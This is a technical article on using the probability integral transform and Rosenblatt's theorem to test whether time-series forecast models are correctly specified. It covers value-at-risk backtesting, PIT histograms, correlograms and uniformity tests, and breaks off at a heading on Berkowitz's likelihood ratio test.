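# Using predictive distributions to test whether a time-series model is correctly specified

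## Predictive distributions and the theorem behind the checks

A time series is a sequence of observations in time order, such as quarterly inflation or the daily return on a share index. A time-series model describes how each observation depends on the ones before it and on chance. Once fitted to data, the model implies a predictive distribution, which gives the probability that the next observation will fall in any given range. Central banks and weather services publish forecasts of this kind. Statisticians and econometricians also use predictive distributions to test the model that produced them, by comparing each distribution with the outcome that followed.

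Predictive distributions are hard to compare with outcomes because each period supplies one distribution and only one outcome, and the distribution usually changes from period to period. We can instead record, for each outcome, the probability that its distribution gave to values at or below it. If the model is right, these numbers behave like independent draws from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1. In the long run, a tenth of them fall in each tenth of the interval, and no value helps to predict the next. This holds for any model of a continuous quantity, however complicated its dynamics. Ronald Fisher introduced the underlying transformation in the 1932 edition of *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. Murray Rosenblatt published the version for dependent observations in 1952, and Philip Dawid used it in a general argument about how to judge forecasts in 1984.

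### Models, forecasts and what counts as correct

The distribution function of an uncertain quantity Y is F(y) = P(Y ≤ y), the probability that Y is at most y. It rises from 0 to 1 as y increases. Where F is smooth, its slope f is the density, which is high where outcomes are likely. The inverse of F gives quantiles. For example, F⁻¹(0.05) is the value that Y falls below with probability 5%. N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal, N(0, 1).

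A conditional distribution is the distribution of a variable given other information. Tomorrow's rainfall has one distribution for a person who knows only the season and another for a person who has seen this evening's pressure chart, and both can be correct. A forecast distribution is therefore correct or incorrect relative to an information set, which is everything the forecast may depend on. In the simplest case, the information set for period t is the series' own past, y_1 to y_(t-1), but it can also include other variables, such as interest rates in a forecast of inflation. F_t denotes the model's distribution function for y_t, and G_t denotes the true conditional distribution function, which nobody observes.

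Two families of models cover most of what follows. A first-order autoregression has the form

y_t = a + φ y_(t-1) + σ e_t,

where the e_t are independent standard normal draws, often called noise. Its predictive distribution is N(a + φ y_(t-1), σ²). The centre moves with the last observation while the spread stays put. A GARCH model (the letters stand for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) keeps the centre fixed and moves the spread, which suits financial returns, where calm and turbulent stretches alternate. In its common form,

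y_t = √h_t e_t, with h_t = ω + α y_(t-1)² + β h_(t-1).

With ω = 0.05, α = 0.10, β = 0.85 and returns in per cent, the long-run variance is 1. If the variance is 1 and the market rises or falls by 4% in a day, the next day's variance is 0.05 + 1.6 + 0.85 = 2.5, and the central 95% range widens from about ±2.0% to about ±3.1%.

The analyst does not know the parameters (a, φ and σ, or ω, α and β), so estimates them, typically by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable. A model is correctly specified, given a stated information set, if some parameter value makes F_t equal G_t in every period. This standard is strict, so an autoregression with the right φ and normal noise is misspecified if the real noise has heavier tails. The strictness is justified in practice because, as Diebold, Gunther and Tay showed in *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (1997),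 the correct distribution minimises every user's expected loss among all forecasts made from the same information. They found no ranking of two wrong distributions that every user would share.

A model can also be correct given the information it uses but leave out relevant past information. If inflation, y_t, depends on its last two values, a model that uses only the last one may give the right distribution of y_t given y_(t-1), but not given the whole past. Econometricians call this dynamic misspecification.

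An analyst can check a model in-sample, on the data used to fit it, or out-of-sample, on later data not used to fit it. Either way, the check usually ends in a statistical test that either rejects the model or doesn't. The size of a test is the rate at which it rejects a correct model, and analysts commonly set it at 5%. Its power is the rate at which it rejects a wrong model, which depends on how the model is wrong. For example, a test can have high power against a wrong variance but none against missing dependence.

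### The probability integral transform

The position of an outcome within its forecast distribution is

u_t = F_t(y_t),

the probability integral transform, or PIT. If the forecast is N(1, 4), with standard deviation 2, and the outcome is 3, the outcome lies one standard deviation above the mean and its PIT value is Φ(1) = 0.84. An outcome at the forecast median gets 0.5 and one at the 90th percentile gets 0.9, as *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains the scale.

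The basic result concerns a single quantity Y with a continuous distribution function F: then F(Y) is uniform on 0 to 1. For the proof, pick any number a strictly between 0 and 1. Because F is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, it takes the value a somewhere. Let q be the largest point at which it does. (If F is flat for a while at height a, this is the right-hand end of the flat stretch; otherwise there is only one such point.) F never decreases, so F(Y) ≤ a happens exactly when Y ≤ q. Hence

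P(F(Y) ≤ a) = P(Y ≤ q) = F(q) = a.

A variable that falls at or below a with probability a, for every a, is uniform. The argument uses continuity only to guarantee that F takes the value a instead of jumping over it. F does jump for counts and other discrete outcomes, so they need a modified transform.

In the 1930s Fisher, Karl Pearson and Jerzy Neyman each proposed significance tests that start from this fact. E. S. Pearson (1938), in *The probability integral transformation for testing goodness of fit*, remarked on how unfamiliar the problem was. Statisticians had intuitions about which test suits which departure from a normal distribution, but these hardly carried over to a variable that should be uniform. One remedy is to transform u_t again, into the normal score z_t = Φ⁻¹(u_t), which is standard normal whenever u_t is uniform. This also stretches out the two ends of the interval, where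 forecast failures often show.

### Rosenblatt's theorem

The one-variable result covers only independent draws from one fixed distribution, but successive observations in a time series depend on one another, and each has its own forecast distribution. The method still works because F_t is a conditional distribution, so it already accounts for the dependence.

Suppose the model is right, so that F_t = G_t in every period, with the series' own past as the information set and every F_t continuous. The short proof in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) takes the observations one at a time:

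1. Fix a history y_1, …, y_(t-1). Given this history, F_t is one particular continuous distribution function and y_t is a draw from it. The one-variable result applies, so P(u_t ≤ a | y_1, …, y_(t-1)) = a.
2. The history does not appear on the right-hand side. Whatever happened before, u_t has the same uniform distribution, which means that u_t is independent of the entire history.
3. The earlier values u_1, …, u_(t-1) are functions of that history. So u_t is independent of them as well.
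4. Apply this for t = 2, then t = 3, and so on to T. The joint probability splits into a product: P(u_1 ≤ a_1, …, u_T ≤ a_T) = a_1 × a_2 × … × a_T.

The product in the last step is the joint distribution of T independent uniform variables. In the autoregression, F_t(y_t) = Φ((y_t − a − φ y_(t-1))/σ) = Φ(e_t). In the GARCH model, F_t(y_t) = Φ(y_t/√h_t), which is also Φ(e_t). In both cases the transformed values are independent because they depend only on the noise, which the models assume is independent over time. The theorem extends this result to models written without a separate noise term.

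Rosenblatt, in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952), got the same product by integrating the joint density over a box. He was thinking about samples of vectors rather than forecasting. For a single variable, statisticians already had the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the hypothesised distribution function and the observed one. Under a correct hypothesis, its distribution is the same for every continuous F, but with two or more variables it depends on F. Rosenblatt's transformation turns every hypothesised distribution into the uniform distribution on a cube, so one set of critical values works for all of them. He credited related transformations to Paul Lévy's 1937 book. According to *Enhancement of prediction algorithms by betting* (2021), Lévy had used the uniformity of these values as a foundation for probability theory, which let him avoid Kolmogorov's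 then recent axioms, and Rosenblatt separated the mathematics from that purpose.

Rosenblatt also raised the objection to his own method that a vector with k components has k! possible orders, each giving a different transformation, so an experimenter could try them all and report the one with the desired result. He answered that the same temptation exists wherever several tests are available. Covington and Miller (2026), in *Order invariance of the generalized Rosenblatt transform on standard Borel spaces*, take a single uniform variable and let the analyst choose, after seeing the data, between the usual order and its reverse, keeping whichever gives the smaller value. A test meant to reject 5% of correct models then rejects 10%. Time series leave much less room for this, because the observations arrive in one order and the forecasts follow it.

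### From uniform values back to the model

A correct model gives independent uniform PIT values. A test of specification also needs some assurance that a wrong model will not give such values too. A wrong model cannot do so if its forecasts depend only on the series' own past.

The proof inverts the transform. Assume that each F_t is continuous and strictly increasing, that F_t depends on nothing except y_1, …, y_(t-1), and that the u_t are independent and uniform. F_1 depends on no data at all, so y_1 = F_1⁻¹(u_1) can be recovered from u_1. Knowing y_1 fixes F_2, and then y_2 = F_2⁻¹(u_2). Continuing in this way recovers the whole history from u_1, …, u_(t-1). By assumption u_t is independent of those values, so it is independent of the history y_1, …, y_(t-1), and it is uniform. Therefore

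G_t(y) = P(y_t ≤ y | history) = P(u_t ≤ F_t(y) | history) = F_t(y).

The last step works because F_t(y) is a fixed number once the history is known. The forecast distribution matches the true conditional distribution in every period. Since multiplying the conditional distributions together gives the joint distribution, the model's joint distribution for the series is also correct.

If U is uniform, then F⁻¹(U) has distribution function F, which *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas* (2026) states alongside the PIT result. One can simulate a time-series model by drawing independent uniform numbers and passing each through F_t⁻¹, updating F_t after each draw. A series with independent uniform PIT values has the same probability law as such a simulation.

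A full proof of this direction took much longer to appear in print. Alexander Tsyplakov stated the result without proof in 2011. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, proved it without assuming continuity. Covington and Miller have since extended it to sequences of graphs, matrices and other structured objects. They add a corollary that if the model is wrong, some finite stretch u_1, …, u_m has a joint distribution that is not uniform.

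The result has two limits. First, it holds only for forecasts that use nothing but the series' own past. Forecasts that use other information can be wrong and still give independent uniform values. Second, the theorem is about probability distributions, but an analyst has only one series, and so a single draw of the vector (u_1, …, u_T). Any test has to pool the values across periods, treating u_5 and u_50 as evidence about the same thing, and errors that change from period to period can cancel when pooled.

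### Reading the shape of a wrong forecast

When F_t differs from G_t, the distribution of u_t is no longer uniform given the past, and its shape depends on the error in a simple way. Repeat the first step of the uniformity proof with the true distribution in place of the forecast one, again given the past:

P(u_t ≤ u) = P(y_t ≤ F_t⁻¹(u)) = G_t(F_t⁻¹(u)).

Differentiating with respect to u gives the density. By the chain rule the result is g_t at the point F_t⁻¹(u), times the slope of F_t⁻¹, which is 1/f_t at the same point. So the density of the PIT value at u is

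g_t(F_t⁻¹(u)) / f_t(F_t⁻¹(u)),

the true density over the forecast density, evaluated at the forecast's u-quantile. Diebold and colleagues used this formula in 1997, and Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, still start from it. Where outcomes are twice as likely as the forecast implied, PIT values pile up to twice the uniform height.

Suppose the forecast is N(0, 1) and the truth is N(0, 4), which has standard deviation 2. The forecast probability of an outcome below −1.645 is 5%, but the true probability is Φ(−1.645/2), or about 21%. About 21% of PIT values therefore fall below 0.05, and by symmetry another 21% fall above 0.95. The PIT density drops to 0.5 in the middle, where the forecast put too much probability, so the histogram is U-shaped. The table compares this case with three others, all with normal distributions.

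| Forecast | Truth | PIT values below 0.05 | Density at 0.5 | PIT values above 0.95 | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) | 5% | 1 | 5% | flat |
| N(0, 1), too narrow | N(0, 4) | 21% | 0.5 | 21% | U-shape |
| N(0, 4), too wide | N(0, 1) | 0.05% | 2 | 0.05% | hump |
| N(0, 1), too low | N(0.5, 1) | 1.6% | 0.88 | 12.6% | rises to the right |

A forecast that is too high gives the mirror image of the last row, with a histogram that falls to the right.

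The density formula also shows that the transformation preserves all of the error in a single period. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the truth, is the average of log g_t(y_t) − log f_t(y_t) over outcomes drawn from the truth, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Because the PIT density is the ratio g_t/f_t, Wu and Griffin write this divergence as the divergence of the PIT distribution from uniformity. It is 0.81 in the table's second row and 0.32 in the third, so by this measure halving the standard deviation is a much worse mistake than doubling it.

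A histogram, though, pools many periods, so it estimates the average of the individual PIT densities. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define probabilistic calibration in terms of this average. Their definition requires the mean of G_t(F_t⁻¹(p)) to tend to p for every p between 0 and 1 as the number of periods grows, even if the individual terms differ from p.

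### A running example

A small example shows how much the average can conceal. Let the truth be

y_t = 0.5 y_(t-1) + e_t,

with e_t independent and standard normal. In the long run the variance v of y_t must satisfy v = 0.25 v + 1, which gives v = 4/3. Now suppose an analyst ignores the time order and models the data as independent draws from one normal distribution. With a long sample the estimated mean and variance come out close to 0 and 4/3. Take them as exact, so that the forecast in every period is N(0, 4/3). The true conditional distribution is N(0.5 y_(t-1), 1).

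Each observation, taken on its own, follows N(0, 4/3), so by the one-variable result u_t = Φ(y_t/1.155) is uniform, where 1.155 is the square root of 4/3. The histogram of the u_t is therefore flat apart from sampling noise, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The PIT values are not independent, however. The normal scores are the data rescaled, z_t = y_t/1.155, so they have the same autocorrelations as the series, 0.5 at lag one and 0.25 at lag two. The lag-one autocorrelation of u_t is 0.48. After a PIT value of 0.9, the next value exceeds 0.5 with probability 77% and 0.9 with probability 23%, compared with 50% and 10% for independent uniform values.

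By the density formula, the distribution of u_t in a given period is far from flat. The forecast is too low after a high observation, which tilts the PIT density towards 1, and too high after a low one, which tilts it towards 0. When the last observation is close to zero, the forecast is centred correctly but too wide, with a standard deviation of 1.155 against a true 1, so the density has a hump in the middle. Averaged over all values of the last observation, these densities are exactly uniform.

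The misspecification here is purely dynamic. The model gives the right distribution for someone who knows nothing about the past, but the wrong one for anyone who has seen the previous observation. Gneiting and colleagues call this type of forecaster climatological, after the weather forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every day. The forecast N(0, 4/3) uses no information from outside the series and the model's joint distribution is wrong, so by the inversion argument the PIT values cannot be both uniform and independent. They are uniform, so they must be dependent. That dependence is the only evidence against the model, and an analyst who tests uniformity alone cannot detect it.

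### Dawid's prequential principle

Rosenblatt's theorem lets us test a hypothesis about a whole joint distribution by examining T numbers. *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984), written for the Royal Statistical Society's 150th anniversary, addresses the separate question of whether those are the right numbers to examine. It sets out what Dawid called the prequential approach, from "predictive" (or "probabilistic") and "sequential". This approach assesses a statistical method by having it forecast each observation from the earlier ones and then comparing the forecasts with the outcomes.

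That assessment follows the prequential principle. Dawid writes in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* that the verdict on a forecasting system "should depend only on the forecasts it in fact delivered for that sequence". The assessment therefore uses only the pairs (F_t, y_t) and ignores how the system would have behaved had the data been different.

This rules out some natural criteria. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), consider a forecaster who gives a daily probability of rain, derived from a joint distribution P over all the days. One might compare the frequency of rain with the probabilities that P assigned to each day at the outset, before any weather was known. Those initial probabilities are not among the forecasts issued. Two joint distributions could give the same daily forecasts for the weather that occurred but different initial probabilities, so the comparison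 could pass one forecaster and fail another who issued the same forecasts.

The PIT check obeys the principle because computing u_t requires only F_t and y_t. Significance levels are harder to obtain this way, because they require the distribution the test statistic would have if the forecasts were right. That distribution generally depends on the whole of P, including forecasts for histories that never happened. Dawid and Vovk therefore add a stronger requirement, that the dependence on P should vanish, at least in long series. For continuous outcomes, the PIT check meets this requirement in series of any length, by Rosenblatt's theorem. If the forecasts come from P and P is true, the u_t are independent and uniform whatever P is, so any statistic computed from them has a known distribution.

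Applying the principle requires a forecast, which a model with unknown parameters does not give on its own. Dawid describes two ways to get one. In the plug-in version, the analyst estimates the parameters from y_1, …, y_(t-1), treats the estimates as true when forecasting y_t, and re-estimates them once y_t is observed. The Bayesian version averages the forecasts over the posterior distribution, which weights parameter values by their plausibility given the past data. Both follow the rule that no observation may help to forecast itself. In the conference tutorial *Prequential Analysis*, Dawid warns that breaking this rule causes an over-optimistic "substitution bias".

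Ordinary in-sample checks violate the requirement that each forecast use only earlier data. An analyst who fits one mean and one standard deviation to 500 observations and then computes 500 PIT values has used y_10 and every later observation to forecast y_10. With maximum likelihood estimates of a normal distribution, the normal score z_t is the observation minus the sample mean, divided by the sample standard deviation, so the scores have mean exactly 0 and variance exactly 1. The sample mean and variance of independent standard normal draws would vary around those values. The PIT values therefore look closer to uniform than they should, and a test that ignores this has the wrong size.

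Re-estimating every period keeps later data out of the forecasts but leaves estimation error. Suppose the data are independent draws from N(μ, 1) with μ unknown, and the plug-in forecast after n observations is N(m, 1), where m is their average. The forecast error y_t − m has variance 1 + 1/n, because m has variance 1/n. With n = 10 the forecast understates the variance by about 9%, and the histogram of PIT values tends to be slightly U-shaped even though the model is correctly specified. A Bayesian with a flat prior on μ would issue N(m, 1 + 1/n) instead, and from the second observation on, those PIT values are exactly independent and uniform for every μ. Dawid's principle makes no allowance for estimation error, so it counts the plug-in forecasts as too narrow. But someone testing specification wants to know whether the model would be right at its best parameter value, and for that purpose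 estimation error must be corrected for.

Conversely, a fitted model can forecast well even when its parameter estimates are wrong. Dawid gives the example of a series in which every pair of observations has the same correlation ρ, as happens when all of them share one random component. Maximum likelihood always estimates ρ as 0, its estimate of the mean does not converge to the true value, and its variance estimate converges to (1 − ρ) times the true variance. The forecasts built from these estimates still approach the correct ones, because after enough observations the shared component is effectively known and only independent noise remains to be predicted. The fit is therefore adequate by the prequential standard and for a user who wants only forecasts.

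Checks that use only the forecasts a model issued also can't test how the model behaves after events that never occurred. A GARCH model fitted and checked over ten calm years implies a specific distribution for the return on the day after a 15% market fall. If no such fall occurred in those years, the PIT values contain no direct evidence about whether that distribution is right.

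## Checking density forecasts with histograms, correlograms and likelihood ratios

Large falls matter most to the banks that use models of returns, and in the 1990s their regulators began to rely on those models too. Banks usually summarize their trading risk with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small stated probability, such as 1% a day. VaR is therefore a quantile of a predictive distribution. From 1997, an amendment to the Basle Accord, the international agreement on bank capital, let banks use their own VaR estimates to set the capital they hold against trading losses (Berkowitz, 1999, *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*).

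Before Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), economists had mostly evaluated point forecasts, which give a single number. Their paper, *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, gave three reasons why whole distributions had been neglected. Forecasters could compute them only under restrictive assumptions, few users asked for them, and there was no obvious way to evaluate them. Computers had since made the restrictive assumptions unnecessary, and risk management had created demand for density forecasts. The paper proposed a way to evaluate them.

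### Counting losses beyond a limit

The Basle supervisors checked a bank's VaR model by counting the days in a year of 250 trading days on which the bank's loss exceeded its 1% VaR. Up to four such days were considered normal, and five or more brought penalties. This check is weak. Under the binomial distribution, a bank with a correct model has five or more such days in about 11% of years. If the model understates risk, so that losses exceed the VaR on 2% of days instead of 1%, the bank still has four or fewer in about 44% of years.

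The count also ignores timing. A model that misses changes in volatility may have the right number of excess losses over a decade, but they may be bunched into a few bad months, which can make a bank fail. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature tested only the average rate, and added a test of timing. Let the hit I_t be 1 if the loss on day t exceeds the VaR and 0 otherwise. If the model is right, the hits are independent and each equals 1 with the stated probability p.

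The test compares this hypothesis with a two-state Markov chain, in which the probability of a hit depends on whether the previous day had one. Write π_01 for the probability of a hit after a day without one and π_11 for the probability after a hit. If T_ij counts the days in state j that follow a day in state i, the log-likelihood is

log L(π_01, π_11) = T_00 log(1 − π_01) + T_01 log π_01 + T_10 log(1 − π_11) + T_11 log π_11.

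The best-fitting values are the observed frequencies, for example T_11/(T_10 + T_11) for π_11. The test statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihood at these values and the lower log-likelihood at π_01 = π_11 = p. Under a correct model, the statistic has approximately a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, so the analyst rejects the model at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds 5.99. The analyst can also test the average rate and independence separately, with 1 degree of freedom each.

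The Markov chain uses only the previous day's outcome. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, therefore proposed testing the waiting times between hits. These should average 1/p days, and the chance of a new hit should not depend on how long the wait has lasted. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found the Markov test inappropriate for intraday returns, whose volatility follows a regular pattern, and proposed a regression instead.

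A more basic limitation is that hits test only one quantile. Suppose a bank forecasts N(0, 1) every day, but daily returns follow a Student t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, scaled to have variance 1, which has heavier tails. Returns fall below the forecast's 5% quantile 4.5% of the time, which few tests would distinguish from 5%. But they fall below its 1% quantile 1.5% of the time, and below its 0.1% quantile about 0.46% of the time, more than four times the forecast rate. Hits at the 5% level reveal almost nothing about this error in the tail, and they don't record how large each excess loss was.

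A density forecast is right only if intervals at every level are right, and Diebold and colleagues considered it daunting to test them one by one. The PIT makes separate tests unnecessary because an outcome lies between the forecast's a-quantile and b-quantile exactly when u_t lies between a and b. If the PIT values are independent and uniform, the hits for every interval are therefore independent and occur at the correct rate. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) gives the same reason for replacing many overlapping coverage tests with one test of uniformity. It applies the test to folded values, |2u_t − 1|, which correspond to intervals centred on the median. Folding discards the side of the median on which an outcome fell, so the test cannot detect a PIT density that rises in a straight line from left to right, for which the folded values are still exactly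 uniform.

### Users who disagree about wrong forecasts

Diebold and colleagues showed why there is no general answer to whether a forecast is better than its rivals, a more modest question than whether it is correct. In their set-up, a user takes an action a and suffers a loss L(a, y) when the outcome is y. The user believes the forecast and picks the action with the smallest expected loss under it. The true distribution then determines the average loss from that action.

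Let the truth be N(0, 1) and consider two users. Anna has to guess y and loses (y − a)², so her best action is the forecast's mean. Ben has to guess y² and loses (y² − a)², so his best action is the forecast's mean square. One forecaster offers N(0, 4) and another offers N(1, 1). The N(0, 4) forecast has the right mean, 0, so it costs Anna nothing beyond the unavoidable loss, while N(1, 1) costs her an extra 1. For Ben, the true mean square is 1. The N(0, 4) forecast gives 4 and costs him an extra 9, while N(1, 1) gives 2 and costs him an extra 1. Anna prefers N(0, 4) and Ben prefers N(1, 1). (The paper writes the wide forecast as N(0, 2). The example works only if 2 is the standard deviation, since with variance 2 both forecasts would give Ben a mean square of 2.)

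Diebold and colleagues compare this result to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns how people with different preferences rank social choices. The disagreement disappears when one of the forecasts is correct. A user who believes the true distribution chooses the action with the lowest true expected loss, so an action suggested by a rival forecast cannot have a lower one. The 1997 version of the paper adds that a correct forecast is at least as good for every user as another correct forecast based on less information. If each forecast uses information that the other lacks, there is little to say in general about which is better.

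### Plots instead of a single verdict

Standard tests of whether values are independent and uniform already existed. For example, Diebold and colleagues noted in 1997 that if the values u_t are independent and uniform, the sum of −2 log u_t over m periods has a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. They thought such tests had little practical value, because the analyst cannot tell from a rejection what is wrong or whether the failure is large enough to matter. The values might be independent but not uniform, or uniform but dependent, and the remedy depends on which.

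They recommended two kinds of plot. The first, a histogram of the PIT values, checks uniformity. If the model is correct, the number of values in each bar has a binomial distribution, which gives a confidence interval for the bar's height. With 4,000 values and 20 bars, each bar should hold 200 on average, and between about 173 and 227 in 95% of cases.

Correlograms help check whether the PIT values are independent. They plot the correlation between a series and its own past values at lags of one period, two periods and so on. Diebold and colleagues drew four, for u_t minus its average and for the square, cube and fourth power of that difference. Correlation in the plain differences suggests that the model has missed movements in the mean. Correlation in the squares suggests missed movements in volatility, because turbulent periods push PIT values towards both ends of the interval and calm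 ones keep them near the middle. Correlation in the cubes and fourth powers suggests missed movements in asymmetry and tail weight, respectively. Diebold and colleagues caution in the 1997 version that the type of dependence in the PIT values does not correspond exactly to the dynamics that the model left out.

### Four forecasts of a simulated return series

To see whether the plots reveal known errors, Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 observations from a fat-tailed GARCH process,

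y_t = √h_t e_t, with h_t = 0.01 + 0.13 y_(t-1)² + 0.86 h_(t-1),

where e_t follows a t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1. The long-run variance is 0.01/(1 − 0.13 − 0.86) = 1. They chose the length and the parameters to resemble those of daily asset returns. They used the first 4,000 observations to estimate the models, froze the estimates, and issued forecasts for the last 4,000.

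| Forecast | Histogram of PIT values | Correlograms |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) every period | hump in the middle and a peak at each end | strong correlation in squares and fourth powers |
| Long-run distribution, estimated from the first half | almost flat | strong correlation in squares and fourth powers |
| GARCH with normal noise | slight hump and slight peaks | no sign of missed volatility |
| GARCH with t noise (correct) | flat | no correlation |

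The N(0, 1) forecast has the right long-run mean and variance but is wrong in two ways, and each plot shows one of them. The histogram has a "butterfly" shape because the returns have more values near zero and more extreme values than a normal distribution with the same variance. The correlogram of squares shows the changes in volatility that the forecast ignores.

Replacing the normal with the estimated long-run distribution corrects the histogram but barely changes the correlograms. The running example has the same failure, because the analyst forecasts N(0, 4/3) and ignores the previous observation. Here the dependence appears in the squares of the PIT values rather than in the values themselves, because the past affects the spread of the next return but not its centre.

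The GARCH model with normal noise has the opposite fault. Its estimates of the variance equation are consistent even though the noise distribution is wrong, so it follows volatility well and the correlograms show no problem. The remaining error is in the shape of the density and is easy to overlook. With the variance exactly right, the density formula from the previous section gives a height of 1.17 at the median. About 1.5% of PIT values fall below 0.01, rather than 1%, but only 4.5% fall below 0.05, rather than 5%. A histogram with 20 bars therefore hardly shows the excess of extreme outcomes, because the last bar on each side is slightly too low, though higher than its neighbour. For the N(0, 1) forecast, Diebold and colleagues also drew the histogram with 40 bars, which made the peaks at the ends sharper.

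They repeated this on daily returns of the S&P 500 index, estimating on 4,133 days from July 1962 to December 1978 and forecasting the 4,298 days from 1979 to 1995. The N(0, 1) forecasts produced the butterfly-shaped histogram and strong correlation in the squares. A GARCH model with normal noise, plus a term linking each return to the previous day's shock, removed the correlation but left a slight butterfly. Changing to t noise improved the histogram a little further. The plots thus showed what to change at each step, which a series of rejections would not have done.

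The method works best with thousands of observations. It does not account for error in estimated parameters, on the grounds that this error is negligible in samples of that size and that many forecasts, such as those from surveys, do not come from a model. The histogram's bar-by-bar intervals are also easy to misread. With 20 bars and a 95% interval for each, nearly two-thirds of correct models will have at least one bar outside its limits.

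*Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (2021) avoids this problem by plotting the cumulative share of PIT values up to each point and computing bands that contain the entire curve with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The plot is therefore also a formal test, and the points where the curve leaves the bands show where the forecasts fail. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) uses this test and suggests plotting the difference between the curve and the diagonal, which makes the ends of the interval easier to inspect in large samples.

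### Measuring the distance from uniformity

The classical tests reduce the same curve to one number. Let H(x) be the share of the n PIT values that are at most x. Under uniformity H(x) should be close to x. The three best-known statistics are

- Kolmogorov–Smirnov: the largest value of |H(x) − x|
- Cramér–von Mises: n ∫ (H(x) − x)² dx
- Anderson–Darling: n ∫ (H(x) − x)² / (x(1 − x)) dx

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026) gives them in this form for a general hypothesised distribution.

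The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is best at detecting errors that accumulate over a wide range, such as forecasts that are consistently too low, because the gap then builds up towards the middle of the interval. It is poor at detecting errors at the ends. Its 5% critical value is about √(ln(40)/(2n)), or 0.136 for 100 values. If five of the 100 values fall below 0.01, where one is expected, the gap there is only 0.04, far too small for a rejection. The Cramér–von Mises test averages the squared gap over the interval, so it uses more than the largest gap, but it also gives little weight to the ends because the gaps there are small.

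The Anderson–Darling statistic corrects for this. Under uniformity, H(x) has variance x(1 − x)/n, which shrinks as x approaches 0 or 1. The statistic divides each squared gap by x(1 − x), so a gap of a given size counts about 25 times as much at x = 0.01 as at x = 0.5. This suits financial risk, where the tails matter most. *An evaluation of tests of distributional forecasts* compared five uniformity statistics on forecasts with errors in the mean, variance, skewness or kurtosis. Kolmogorov–Smirnov had the lowest power of the five, and Anderson–Darling had higher power than Kolmogorov–Smirnov in every case. No single statistic has become standard, and in 2026 Wu and Griffin report both, along with Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the histogram's bar heights with their expected values.

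Jerzy Neyman's 1937 smooth test recovers some of the diagnostic value of a plot. It averages a few simple functions of the PIT values, each with mean zero under uniformity, and sums the squares of the scaled averages. The two-term version uses functions proportional to u − 0.5, which detects a tilt, and to 6(u − 0.5)² − 0.5, which detects a U-shape or a hump. Gooijer (2007) found in simulations of multivariate forecasts that the components identify the kind of failure and that the test works at realistic sample sizes, though its false rejection rate sometimes differs from the nominal level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test lacked power in the same simulations, especially for correlated series.

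All these tests can miss errors that are obvious to the eye. In *A powerful goodness-of-fit test using the probability integral transform of order statistics*, Covington and Miller (2025) simulated samples of 200 values from six distributions on the unit interval, each uniform except for a local bump or gap. The table shows how often each test rejected uniformity at the 5% level.

| Test | Bump at edges | Gap at edges | Bump in middle | Gap in middle | Bump at sides | Gap at sides |
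|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson–Darling | 84% | 53% | 39% | 21% | 39% | 26% |
| Neyman, two terms | 77% | 81% | 54% | 33% | 11% | 15% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19% | 11% | 59% | 38% | 52% | 39% |
| Cramér–von Mises | 22% | 15% | 43% | 20% | 26% | 15% |

The "sides" are the areas around the first and third quartiles. A likelihood ratio test against the true alternative rejected essentially every time, so the general-purpose tests missed ample evidence in the data.

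Covington and Miller's alternative, PITOS, applies the PIT a second time, to the sorted values. If the original values are independent and uniform, the j-th smallest value given the i-th smallest follows a known rescaled beta distribution. Applying that distribution's cumulative distribution function to the j-th smallest value gives a new uniform number U, and the p-value 2 min(U, 1 − U) is small when the two sorted values are too close together or too far apart. The test does this for many pairs, about 10,800 when n = 200, with extra coverage near the ends of the interval. It then combines the p-values by converting each to a draw from a Cauchy distribution, averaging the draws and converting the average back to a p-value. Because the p-values depend on one another, the test multiplies the result by 1.15 to keep the rate of false rejections close to its target.

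PITOS had much higher power than the four older tests on all six distributions in the table. It also did well with outliers and heavy tails. On smoother departures, it came first or second for a symmetric U-shape and a symmetric hump, but last for a mild tilt, where the tests differed little. When the distributions were nearly uniform, every test had average power between 28% and 34%, and Anderson–Darling, Cramér–von Mises and Neyman's test all did better than PITOS. Forecasts with a wrong mean or variance give smooth tilts, humps and U-shapes, so PITOS helps most with rarer kinds of failure. *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* presents another new test, which uses several sample statistics jointly. It substantially outperforms the three classical tests when the hypothesised distribution is standard normal, as it is for normal scores.

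None of these tests is designed to detect dependence over time, and their critical values assume there is none. In the running example, the PIT values are exactly uniform but autocorrelated. The average of the normal scores therefore has about three times the variance it would have under independence, and a 5% test that the mean is zero rejects about 26% of the time. The rejection rate stays near 26% however large the sample is, so the test is not a useful way to detect the dependence. An analyst who interprets a rejection as evidence of a nonzero mean will look for an error in the mean that does not exist.

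### Berkowitz's likelihood ratio test

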